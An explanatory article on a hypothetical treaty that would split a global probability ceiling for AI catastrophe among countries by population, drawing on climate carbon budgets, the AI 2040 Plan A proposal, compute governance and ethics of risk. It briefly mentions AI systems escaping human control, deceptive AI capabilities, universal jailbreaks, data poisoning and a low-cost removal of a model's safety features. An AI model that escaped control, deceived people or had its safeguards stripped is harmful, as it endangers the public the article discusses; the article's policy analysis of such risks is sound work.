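# Equal per-person national shares of a global limit on catastrophic AI risk

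## What are equal per-person national shares of AI risk?

Equal per-person national shares are a hypothetical scheme for limiting the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments would agree on a ceiling for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe in a given period, such as a year. They would divide that probability among countries in proportion to population. Each country could use its share by letting companies on its territory develop risky AI systems, or transfer it to a country that wants more.

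Equal per-person shares would give most of the permitted risk to countries that create very little of it. A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and nearly all of them work in the United States or China. Those two countries hold about a fifth of the world's people, so the other countries would receive roughly four fifths of the permitted risk.

### The terms and a small example

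Here, a catastrophe is harm too large for insurance, lawsuits or disaster relief to remedy, such as a pandemic that someone starts with an AI-designed pathogen, or AI systems permanently escaping human control. Catastrophic risk is the probability of such an event over a stated period. A treaty would have to define catastrophe more precisely, because a limit that covered every billion-dollar cyberattack would have to be far higher than one that covered only mass death.

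The risk allowance is the total probability of AI-caused catastrophe that governments would agree to permit in a given period. A national share is one country's part of this allowance. A frontier developer is a company or public body that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States or DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. A frontier state is a country that hosts such developers. A surplus state has a national share larger than the risk its own developers create, while a deficit state has a smaller one.

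The division itself is one line of arithmetic:

national share = risk allowance × (country's population ÷ world population)

Suppose the world has three countries and a billion people, and the treaty permits a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year, or 1,000 chances in a million. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Country | Population | National share | Risk its developers create | Position |
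|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 100 | 700 | deficit of 600 |
| B | 300 million | 300 | 100 | surplus of 200 |
| C | 600 million | 600 | 0 | surplus of 600 |
| World | 1 billion | 1,000 | 800 | 200 to spare |

The world as a whole is within its limit, but country A is not. It must either cut the risk its developers create from 700 to 100 or obtain another 600 from its neighbours. If it buys all 600 from C, the world runs 800 chances in a million each year, because B still has 200 that nobody uses. If A buys those too and its developers take advantage of them, the total rises to the full 1,000. So trade cannot lift the world above the ceiling, though it can bring the world closer to it. (The arithmetic assumes that risks from different countries add up like tonnes of carbon, which is doubtful.)

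Some rich states would also have a surplus. Computing power is a rough guide to where frontier development happens, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less of it than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs with Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Italy would therefore probably have part of its share to sell, alongside Nigeria and Bangladesh.

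With eight billion people and a global limit of a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, each person's share would be a chance of about one in eight trillion. A right that small is useful only when pooled with millions of others. In the simplest form of the scheme, national governments do this pooling.

### Where the parts come from

The idea that a risk can be "spent" comes from risk management, which nuclear and aviation regulators use. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies risk management to AI companies. It starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer to state this as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a limit on the probability of a harmful scenario that the developer describes in words. One of their examples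 is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The risk allowance takes this second form, with a numerical probability and a catastrophe described in words.

Campos and colleagues suggest that a developer can treat its risk tolerance as a budget and choose which risks to allocate it to, up to the limit. A company that cares most about coding ability, which also helps people who attack computer systems, might allocate a large part of its budget to the risk of cyber-misuse. The framework uses paired thresholds to turn the budget into something engineers can check. If a model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous ability, the developer must have safeguards of a certain strength in place. In a fictional illustration, a model that solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a test of hacking skill, triggers a requirement for a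 specified level of security, which is supposed to keep the yearly risk of large economic damage under 1%. A developer that cannot provide the safeguards must pause development.

The framework defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI, which regulators should in principle set democratically. Its model is the US Federal Aviation Administration, which limits catastrophic aircraft failures to fewer than one in a billion flight hours. No regulator sets such a limit for AI, so under the framework each developer would set and publish its own tolerance. But if ten companies each allowed themselves a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, the world would face a chance of nearly 10%, assuming the risks are independent. Someone therefore has to set the total and divide it. With national shares, governments would agree on the total, each country would receive a share, and each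 government would divide its share among the developers on its territory.

The rule for dividing the limit among countries comes from climate policy, where it is called contraction and convergence. The Global Commons Institute devised it in the early 1990s. Under the proposal, a global cap on greenhouse gas emissions would shrink over time to a safe level. Countries' entitlements would start at their current emissions and reach an equal amount per person by an agreed date. After that, every country's entitlement would fall with the cap.

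As of October 2026, no known treaty or official proposal divides a permitted probability of AI catastrophe among countries by population. Existing proposals for cap-and-trade in AI have other aims. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) argues for rewarding efficiency because the industry's habit of scaling up has pushed aside academics and smaller companies and increased energy use. It does not address catastrophe.

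### The nearest proposal: Plan A

The published proposal closest to national shares is *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group. The group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, leads either to human extinction or to an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* describes, year by year, how the United States and China could instead strike a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. The group offers this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

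Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote a little of the scenario himself, describes the deal, which begins with chips. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They also trace existing chips, 98.5% of which they could find by the scenario's estimate, and move them into data centres that each side's auditors may inspect. AI companies keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate.

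Cap-and-trade begins in the early 2030s, when AI starts to produce explosive economic growth. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, quotes the central passage in *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026). The participating countries agree that their production of robots and computing hardware may grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and the equivalent of five billion Nvidia H100 chips. Demand exceeds the cap by so much that a permit for a single robot costs around $200,000. According to Antoine Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments auction the permits and use the proceeds to pay the public a regular "citizen's dividend".

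The published accounts do not quite agree on the limit. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise a long interview with Kokotajlo, describe a cap of one doubling a year. That cap may apply to economic growth, while the fourfold figure refers to the output of machines. Most of Plan A's rules concern specialised AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if the production of consumer hardware looked set to reach about twice its current level, governments might have to cap that too, or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that nobody can train AI on them.

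McCluskey expects dividing the cap among the countries to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. He points out that a per-person limit would reduce China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to a limit based on whatever each country has when it signs. He sees no Schelling point between them, meaning a solution so obvious that both sides would settle on it without much argument.

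McCluskey's comment is about robots, where he thinks China is ahead. For frontier AI, the two countries' interests are probably reversed. Plan A assumes that the United States leads, so dividing by current use would favor it, while dividing by population would give China about four times the American share. The problem McCluskey raises remains, because either rule would still put one of the two countries at a large disadvantage, and the agreement needs both.

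Plan A's permits limit the number of robots and chips, whereas national shares of risk would limit the probability of catastrophe. A cap on machines does not fix that probability. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo, Plan A's author, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts the plan. Every country could stay within its quota of chips and robots, and the world would still run that risk. If governments had started from a risk allowance of, say, 1% for the whole period, the risk under Plan A would be about fifteen times that allowance by Kokotajlo's estimate.

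Capping risk instead of chips would also give developers more reason to look for safer methods. If a company discovered a safer way to train its models, a cap on risk would free part of the national share for other projects or for sale. A cap on chips would give the company no extra room, because it would still use as many chips as before. But inspectors can count chips and not probabilities, so a working version of national shares might have to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for risk. It might then look more like Plan A than supporters of national shares would want.

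The two schemes also treat the remaining countries differently. Under Plan A they join as what Astral Codex Ten describes as not-quite-voting observers, who follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. The same post calls this "a nice gesture" but not strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* singles out a line of the scenario that gives even the power to ban a dangerous training method to a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout". National shares would weight countries by population. India or Indonesia would then own something that frontier states need, and would not have to rely on those states' generosity.

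### What a country without frontier developers could do with its share

Such a country could sell its share permanently. In the three-country example, C could sell all 600 of its units to A, whose developers would then carry on as before. A would have paid C, but C's people would face the same danger as they would without the treaty.

A country could lease its share to a deficit state for a fixed number of years. This would suit a government that hopes to have its own AI industry later, expects the price of shares to rise, or wants to see how the deficit state behaves before renewing.

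A country could also leave its share unused. It would earn nothing, but if the rules stop anyone else from using the share, everyone is safer. Suppose C refuses every offer. Country A can then buy at most B's 200 spare units, which gives it 300 in all, so it must cut the risk from its developers by more than half. The world's yearly risk falls to 400 chances in a million, compared with 800 if C sells to A and B's spare units stay unused. C would achieve this without building any AI models, but it would give up whatever A would have paid.

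## Can catastrophic AI risk be divided like carbon emissions?

Governments can divide carbon emissions among countries because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere. A tonne from a power station in Poland warms the planet as much as a tonne from a lorry in Peru, so Peru can sell Poland the right to emit that tonne without changing the effect on the climate. Emissions are also fairly easy to count, because chemists know how much carbon a barrel of oil contains and governments already record how much oil people burn.

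Warming is also nearly proportional to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes raises the global temperature by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. Scientists can therefore convert a temperature limit into a carbon budget, which is the amount of carbon dioxide that the world can still emit while keeping a given chance of staying below that limit.

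The latest Global Carbon Budget, an annual report by an international group of climate scientists, puts the carbon dioxide budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026). At the 2026 rate of 43.3 billion tonnes a year, the world would exhaust it in less than four years. Portfolio's *Megtorpanó kibocsátás, gyorsuló melegedés* (2026) gives the report's other budgets as 510 billion tonnes for 1.7°C and 1,035 billion for 2°C. If governments divided the 2°C budget equally among eight billion people, each person would get about 130 tonnes to last until the world stops adding carbon dioxide to the air.

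These budgets are estimates, and scientists revise them. A year earlier, CSIRO's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* had put the 1.5°C budget at 170 billion tonnes. A year of emissions should have left about 127 billion, so scientists must have revised the estimate upward by more than 20 billion tonnes. That revision equals about half a year's emissions, and a treaty could accommodate it.

National shares of AI risk would divide a probability, whereas a treaty based on a carbon budget would divide tonnes of carbon dioxide. Governments would need to consider probability only when choosing the size of the carbon budget. The IPCC estimated that a budget of 500 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards gave a 50% chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, and that a budget of 300 billion tonnes gave an 83% chance. After choosing a budget, countries could trade tonnes without considering probabilities.

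Like carbon emissions, an engineered pathogen or an AI system that had escaped human control would cross borders, so where a catastrophe started would make little difference to who suffered. But where an AI project is based can make a large difference to how likely a catastrophe is. For example, a model is harder to steal from a well-guarded data centre than from a careless start-up. Transferring the right to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide doesn't change the amount emitted, but moving an AI project may make it more dangerous.

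### Adding up the risks

Suppose that ten AI projects, each in a different country, each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. If the projects fail independently of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 minus the chance that all ten avoid it:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₀)

With every p at 0.1%, the total is about 1.0%. Simple addition gives almost the same answer, so governments could treat small independent risks much like tonnes. (The shortcut fails for large risks. Ten independent projects at 10% each make a total of 65%, not 100%.)

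But AI projects may not be independent. They might share a flaw that makes them all fail together, or they might race each other and take more risks than they would alone. The table shows how much this matters, again with invented figures.

| Ten projects | Risk of each project | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Half of each project's risk comes from one shared flaw | 0.1% | 0.55% |
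| All of the risk comes from one shared flaw | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Independent, but a race doubles each project's risk | 0.2% | 2.0% |

Shared flaws are plausible because developers use similar methods, data and software. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which is about insurance for AI, lists several ways many systems could fail at once. Attackers could poison the data that all developers train on. Someone could discover a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards of many different models. A standard that nearly everyone uses to connect AI systems to other software could have a security hole.

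*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the correlation between failures near one for AI agents that run on the same underlying model. Models from rival developers presumably have less in common. The paper is about financial losses, where correlation makes things worse because a bank whose agents all fail on the same day must cover every loss at once. But for a catastrophe that can happen only once, such as permanently losing control of AI, ten simultaneous failures are no worse than one, so correlation makes the total risk smaller than the sum of the individual risks.

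If governments simply added up the separate risks and kept the sum within the treaty's ceiling, the chance of at least one catastrophe would also stay within it, because that chance can never exceed the sum, however the risks are correlated. But this method would be too strict, and would forbid some projects that the ceiling would allow.

It would, however, make a national share hard to interpret. Suppose all ten projects have the same flaw, and one country closes its project and sells its share of 0.1%. Closing the project doesn't reduce the risk, because the other nine still have the flaw. If the buyer uses the share for a new project with a different flaw, the real risk doubles from 0.1% to about 0.2%. The treaty's register would show no change, because one project of 0.1% has replaced another.

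If governments counted against each country only the risk its project adds, ten projects that share one flaw would all count as zero, because each adds nothing to the risk from the other nine. Governments could instead split the shared 0.1% risk equally and count 0.01% against each country, which is how the Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, would divide it. But if nine countries then closed their projects, the tenth country's count would rise tenfold even though it had changed nothing, which doesn't happen when countries count their carbon emissions.

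Racing is more dangerous than correlation because it can push the world above the ceiling while every country appears to comply. Suppose an eleventh developer, with a risk of 0.1%, joins the ten independent projects. The others hurry to stay ahead and skip some safety tests, which raises their risk from 0.1% to 0.12% each. The newcomer has added about 0.3 percentage points to the world's risk, but its government would need to buy shares for only 0.1. Regulators could correct this by remeasuring every project after each new entry, but then other countries would have to find extra shares because of a decision they did not make.

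Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competition among AI developers or states would lead to catastrophic harm within five years, or 7% if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. This suggests that a treaty could reduce the danger by easing this competition. But the survey did not measure how much each extra developer adds to everyone else's risk, which a trading scheme would need.

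Risk management for single AI systems raises the same problem on a smaller scale. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a risk budget for a deployed system, divided among its data, hardware and models. It adds the three parts together as a working convention, without claiming that they are independent. Whoever calibrates the ratings has to assign the interactions to one part or another. Governments could adopt a similar convention for countries, but it would be harder to agree on because each country has a reason to dispute its rating.

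### Permission to create risk and exposure to it

If a global limit of one in a thousand is divided equally among the world's eight billion people, each person's share is one in eight trillion. That share is the amount of risk a person is allowed to create, not the risk they face. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a one-in-a-thousand risk gives each person a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in it.

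Permission to create risk can be divided among countries, but exposure to that risk cannot. In the three-country example, if A buys and uses C's 600 units, C can no longer use them. One person's exposure does not reduce anyone else's, and nobody can transfer their exposure to someone else. A country that ships its toxic waste abroad moves the danger elsewhere, but when C sells its units to A, C's people still face the same pandemic as A's.

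An argument that treats AI risk as a commons can confuse exposure to the risk with permission to create it. For example, someone might argue that because everyone bears the risk, everyone should own an equal part of the right to create it. But someone who accepts that everyone bears the risk could just as well conclude that everyone should have a veto, or that nobody should have the right at all. The argument for equal shares also requires a moral claim about who owns the permission.

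The premise is not exactly right either, because a country with few hospitals would lose more people in a pandemic than a country with many. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for reducing them. Selling shares would pay some of the vulnerable people, but it would make them less vulnerable only if their governments spent the money on things like vaccines and disease surveillance.

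### Measuring the chance of catastrophe

Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe the way an inspector measures fuel, so a treaty would have to rely on expert judgement. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then may revise their own. The panel came from 37 countries and answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. From a list of 24 kinds of risk, the experts considered those they knew about and, for each one, divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

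The panel estimated that, if companies and governments carried on as before, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons. With cost-effective precautions, that estimate fell to 12%.

A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year, or 47,000 chances in a million. The imaginary treaty in the three-country example permits 1,000 in a million. If the panel is right, and the treaty defines catastrophe as the panel did, a frontier state could buy every other country's share and still be far over its limit.

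Other estimates are lower. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Spread over five years, even 0.35% is about 700 chances in a million a year, which would fit under the ceiling. Much of the gap comes from differing definitions, since at least one tournament counted only events that killed hundreds of millions of people. Some of it may also come from who answered. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes a higher probability than skilled general forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Before dividing a global limit, governments would have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe and whose estimates to use.

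The panel's experts disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes. The published 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the uncertainty in the panel's average, and individual experts' estimates varied more widely. About 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America, so most of the countries with shares to sell would have had little part in producing the estimate.

The estimates for different risks do not combine into a total, either. The panel's five most severe risks have probabilities of 21.5%, 21.0%, 18.0%, 16.6% and 12.8%. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63% if these were independent, but only 21.5% if the catastrophes always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps a terrorist make a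 bioweapon could belong under either dangerous capabilities or weapons.

Experience will not quickly show which estimate of catastrophic AI risk is correct. Aviation regulators can check their estimates against millions of flights, but each year provides only one observation of whether an AI catastrophe occurs. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% if the true risk is 1% a year, and about 99% if it is 0.1%. Ten such years would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of ten.

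The developers do not supply the missing numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' published safety policies and found that none expressed risk tolerance as severity times probability. Meta scored highest on this part of the test, with 22%. Its policy describes in words the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI sets a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or certain cyberattacks, but gives no probability. A government with a share of 100 chances in a million could not work out from these policies how much of that share each company was using.

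### Computing power as a proxy

A treaty could avoid these estimates by rationing something that inspectors can count, and the obvious candidate is computing power, or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Governments can deny chips to rule-breakers, whereas they can hardly stop people from copying an algorithm. Regulators can also quantify compute, which a scheme of tradable shares requires.

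Compute has some connection with danger, because models generally become more capable as developers train them with more of it. But the connection keeps changing, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute every year. Suppose the amount needed halves each year. After five years, an unchanged quota would be enough to train a model that originally required 32 times as much compute. To hold the risk steady, governments would have to keep shrinking the quota and agree on how fast to do so.

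Sastry and colleagues reply that the best models will keep needing more compute, so governments can keep regulating the few companies that build them. This is a good answer for a regulator who wants to watch the frontier, but it is less useful for a risk allowance, which limits the absolute level of danger. A model that can help someone start a pandemic does not become safe just because other companies have built better ones.

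Some dangerous models may never need much compute. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, a scientific tool that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human. Training it took fewer than 10²³ computing operations, around a hundredth of what a general model like GPT-4 needed. A similarly small model that designed pathogens would use very little of a national compute quota.

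A model's risk can also rise after training while its training compute hardly changes. For $200 and with a single chip, researchers removed the safety features from Llama 2 Chat, a model that Meta had released publicly, so that it answered most requests for harmful information. A company can also make a model much harder to misuse without training it on fewer chips. A quota based on compute would treat a careful company and a careless one the same if they used equal amounts.

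Deployment also makes risk harder to divide among countries. Banerjee and Raju argue that how dangerous a model is depends partly on who uses it and for what. A company might train a model in one country and run it in twenty others. A treaty that counted only training compute would assign all the risk to the first country, even if the dangerous use happened in another.

### Would a rough measure be good enough?

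Supporters of national shares can reply that climate treaties never had a perfect measure either. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries, covered several greenhouse gases and so needed an exchange rate between them. It counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and later rules raised the figure to 25 and then 28. No single figure is correct, because methane traps much more heat than carbon dioxide but mostly disappears from the air within a few decades. Its warming effect is around 80 times that of carbon dioxide over twenty years, but less than 30 times over a century. Negotiators chose to measure over a century, and countries traded emissions on that basis.

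A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set something like an exchange rate between kinds of AI training. It required developers to report models that used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, or more than 10²³ for models trained on biological sequence data. The order therefore treated an operation on biological data as equivalent to about a thousand ordinary ones, though it did not trade one kind of compute against the other.

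A treaty could extend this idea and adjust each project's compute for its algorithms, training data and safeguards. Campos and colleagues propose paired thresholds that tie a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs, and these suggest how safeguards might count. With a table of such pairs, a government could count less compute for a dangerous model if its developer had protected it well.

This reply refutes the objection that a treaty must wait for exact probabilities, but it does not show that the errors would be small enough. The methane figures differ by a factor of three or four, depending on the period negotiators choose. But the estimates of catastrophic AI risk put the world either well under the hypothetical ceiling or 47 times over it. Developers would also look for activities whose risk the exchange rates understated. If the rate for small biological models was too low, companies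 would have a reason to build more of them, and the total risk could rise while the total number of units stayed the same.

Governments could leave a margin for error, as they do when they choose a carbon budget with an 83% chance of success over one with a 50% chance. For the 1.5°C limit, that choice shrinks the budget by 40%. The margin for AI would have to be much larger, perhaps large enough to rule out the models that frontier states most want to build. Too small a margin would also be harder to correct. If a carbon budget is too generous, countries can make deeper cuts in the next period, but they may not get that chance after an AI catastrophe.

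So governments could probably divide adjusted compute among countries, but not the risk itself. Such a scheme would work best for large general-purpose models, where compute is a better guide to danger, and would need separate rules for small specialised ones. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review compute thresholds at least once a year, and the exchange rates would need review just as often. A country that leased out its share for ten years would not know how much computing power its units would allow in the tenth year, or how dangerous that computing power would be.

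## Does every person have an equal claim to a share of the risk?

A government that could measure its share of AI risk would still need a reason to accept that shares should be equal per person. The best-known reason comes from climate politics. In the early 1990s, campaigners argued that nobody owns the atmosphere, so everyone should have an equal share of its capacity to absorb pollution.

### The argument from a shared atmosphere

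The World Resources Institute, an American research group, ranked India as the world's fifth-largest contributor of greenhouse gases. In *Global Warming in an Unequal World*, Agarwal and Narain (1991) objected to the method behind this ranking. By the institute's figures, people released 31.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and natural sinks such as oceans and forests absorbed 17.5 billion. The institute had in effect credited each country with part of this absorption in proportion to its emissions, so the biggest polluters received the most credit.

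Agarwal and Narain kept the institute's emission figures but divided the absorption among countries by population. India had 16.2% of the world's people, and its carbon dioxide emissions equalled only about 6% of what the sinks absorbed. The United States had 4.7% of the people, and its emissions equalled 26% of what the sinks absorbed. Under this method, India's net contribution of all greenhouse gases fell from the equivalent of 230 million tonnes of carbon to 0.7 million, while the American figure rose from 1,000 million to 1,532 million.

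They proposed turning these shares into tradable quotas that together equalled what the sinks absorb. India could sell its unused quota for about $8.3 billion a year. Countries that emitted more than the quotas they held or bought would pay fines into a fund to help countries harmed by climate change and to develop cleaner technology.

The philosopher Peter Singer made a similar case in *One World* (2002). As a review in One Country recounts, he imagines a village where everyone pours their waste down a giant sink. Nobody minds how much anyone pours in until the sink starts to back up, and then the villagers need a rule. Singer sees no reason why anyone should start with a larger claim than anyone else. Caney (2012), in *Just Emissions*, writes that Singer would also disregard past emissions, for the practical reason that countries would find it easier to agree.

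Aubrey Meyer, co-founder of the Global Commons Institute, based contraction and convergence on the same equality. The institute also wanted harm counted equally. In a submission to climate negotiators, it objected to economists who converted damage into money at current exchange rates, because this made harm to people in poor countries look small.

The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody made the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon.
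2. Nobody has a prior title to it.
3. It is scarce, so one person's use leaves less for others.
4. If nobody made a scarce thing and nobody has a prior title to it, everyone has an equal claim to it.

The conclusion is that everyone has an equal claim to the atmosphere's capacity. The fourth premise, the moral one, is disputed. In *Natural Resources*, the philosopher Chris Armstrong describes the premise's appeal, which is that equal shares of a gift from God or nature look like a birthright, but he rejects the premise. *Revisiting the Common Ownership of the Earth* (2016) starts from a weaker claim, that everyone may claim a living from the earth and nobody has a prior claim to the resources needed for it. Someone could accept that and conclude only that everyone should have enough.

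### Why common ownership may not mean equal shares

People who own something together can divide it in many ways. Three sisters who inherit a house might split the rent equally, give the most to the one who is ill, or take a vote. Starkey (2012), in *Personal carbon trading*, surveys schemes that would give each person a carbon allowance and finds strong arguments that equal allowances are not completely fair. Büchs, Bardsley and Schnepf report one of these arguments, that some groups may emit more because of circumstances they can't easily change. A family in a draughty house far from any bus route might be an example.

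The second premise is also weaker than it seems. The University of Bristol's *Sharing the world's natural resources* points out that forests absorb greenhouse gases as well as the atmosphere, and that countries claim to own the forests within their borders. Agarwal and Narain accepted this in principle, writing that ideally each nation would count its own forests and soils, and only the oceans and the lower atmosphere would be a common heritage. But in their calculations they divided all the absorption among nations in proportion to population.

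Simon Caney raises a more basic objection. He favours global equality, but he thinks people are entitled to a fair total package of goods, not an equal amount of each. An egalitarian therefore has no reason to object if one person has a smaller carbon allowance and a correspondingly larger income. Restricting the argument for equal shares to things nobody owns doesn't avoid this objection. Seabed minerals, ocean fish, satellite orbits and the radio spectrum are also global commons, so the argument supports at most an equal share of the combined value of all the commons.

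Caney adds that people don't want emissions for their own sake. Someone allowed to emit three quarters of a tonne is no worse off than someone allowed a full tonne if the first person has more efficient equipment and gets just as much energy. Similarly, a country that isn't allowed to train dangerous models could be as well off as one that is, if it can use the models that others build. Under Caney's approach, governments would therefore negotiate over a package of access, money and safety, in which shares of risk were only one item.

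Some goods, such as votes, call for strict equality. Caney agrees that a citizen with a high income should not be limited to half a vote, because equal votes express equal status. He puts emissions in the same category as holidays and restaurant meals, but a permission to endanger the whole world is harder to put there. If Americans could impose risks on Nigerians but not the other way round, Nigerians could fairly conclude that their lives were being treated as less important. However, the comparison with votes also creates a problem for defenders of equal shares, since citizens may not sell their votes, which suggests that countries should not be allowed to sell their shares.

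If countries can sell all their permits, giving them permits amounts to giving them money, and Caney sees no reason to distribute this money by a different rule from other money. The same objection would apply to national shares of AI risk, because a country without frontier developers would benefit from its share mainly by selling or leasing it.

Supporters of equal shares have two main replies. The first is practical, that governments will never agree on a complete theory of global justice and so should settle emissions separately. Caney answers that separating the issues can itself cause deadlock, because China and India would not accept limits that ignored their development. The negotiators who protected the ozone layer succeeded by adding technology, money and the threat of trade restrictions to the deal. The second reply comes from Torpman, who concludes in *Isolationism and the equal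 per capita view* that the bad consequences critics attribute to treating emissions in isolation either don't follow from it or don't matter to whether it is right. Governments that divide one good equally can still redistribute others.

### Are equal shares a good way to help the poor?

Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, two American legal scholars, argue in *Should Greenhouse Gas Permits Be Allocated on a Per Capita Basis* that equal per-person permits face serious objections on grounds of both welfare and fairness. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center gives two of the reasons. The first is that equal permits ignore how much each person benefits from a climate treaty. An Indian gains more than a Russian from slower warming, so if both get the same permits, the Indian gains more from the treaty overall. The second is that permits go to governments, which may waste or steal the proceeds.

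Population is also a poor guide to poverty. Italy is much richer than Burundi but has about four times as many people, so it would receive about four times as large a share of AI risk and would probably have more of it to sell.

The point about unequal benefits is weaker for AI. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, a treaty that prevents it protects a Russian and an Indian equally. The other two points still apply, but only against people who defend shares as a form of aid. A co-owner of a house is entitled to her part of the rent even if another owner is poorer. Supporters who think of shares as property can therefore accept that aid would do more for the poor and still defend equal shares, if their argument about ownership succeeds.

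### Permission to endanger other people

For AI, the ownership argument fails at its first premise, because nothing absorbs a chance of catastrophe the way the atmosphere absorbs some carbon. Agarwal and Narain gave no country a quota for CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because nature has no sink for them. They proposed that no country should be allowed to make them. By the same reasoning, the permitted risk from AI would be zero. Caney is less strict, since he counts the atmosphere's capacity to take CFCs, up to a safe limit, as a shared resource. But AI risk has no safe limit, because the danger falls in proportion to the probability and reaches zero only when the probability does.

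Tim Hayward (Carnegie Council, 2007) argued that recognising any human right to pollute would be a mistake. Caney disagrees because people may need to burn fuel to cook or keep warm, in which case a right to emit can protect their lives. Hayward's position is stronger for AI than for carbon, because it is hard to think of anyone who needs to create a risk of global catastrophe to meet such basic needs.

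Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Others may override this right only if the exposure is part of an equitable social practice of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, other drivers might kill me, but I may drive too, and even if I don't, I benefit from the lorries that bring my food and the ambulances that can reach me.

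Frontier AI involves no such exchange of risks. A farmer in Bangladesh faces danger from projects in California but creates none for Californians. To meet Hansson's test, the practice would have to benefit her in some other way, such as better medicine, cheaper goods or a payment.

The benefit might have to be large. Suppose the ceiling is one in a thousand a year and the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. The expected loss is then eight million lives a year. About 60 million people now die each year from all causes, so AI would have to prevent more than one in eight of those deaths to keep the average person's chance of surviving the year unchanged. Higher incomes would count as well, so AI might pass the test without saving that many lives. But the benefits also have to reach the farmer. If new treatments reach California twenty years before her district, she is much less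 likely to gain overall.

Giving her an equal right to create risk does not pass the test on its own, because she cannot use that right. It helps her only if someone buys it and she gets something from the sale.

### A licence or compensation?

An equal share could be a licence to impose risk or compensation for bearing it. With a licence, each country may create a set amount of risk, sell that permission or do neither. With compensation, developers pay for all the risk they create, and the money goes to the people who face that risk, in equal amounts if they are equally exposed.

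In the three-country example, suppose each unit of risk costs $1 million under either scheme and A buys all the licences it needs from C.

| Country | Licence: net result | Compensation: charge paid | Compensation: money received | Compensation: net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pays $600m | $700m | $80m | pays $620m |
| B | nothing | $100m | $240m | gains $140m |
| C | gains $600m | nothing | $480m | gains $480m |

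With compensation, each of the billion people in this small world receives 80 cents. B's people get nothing from the sale of licences because A happened to buy from C, but they would receive compensation because they face the same danger as everyone else.

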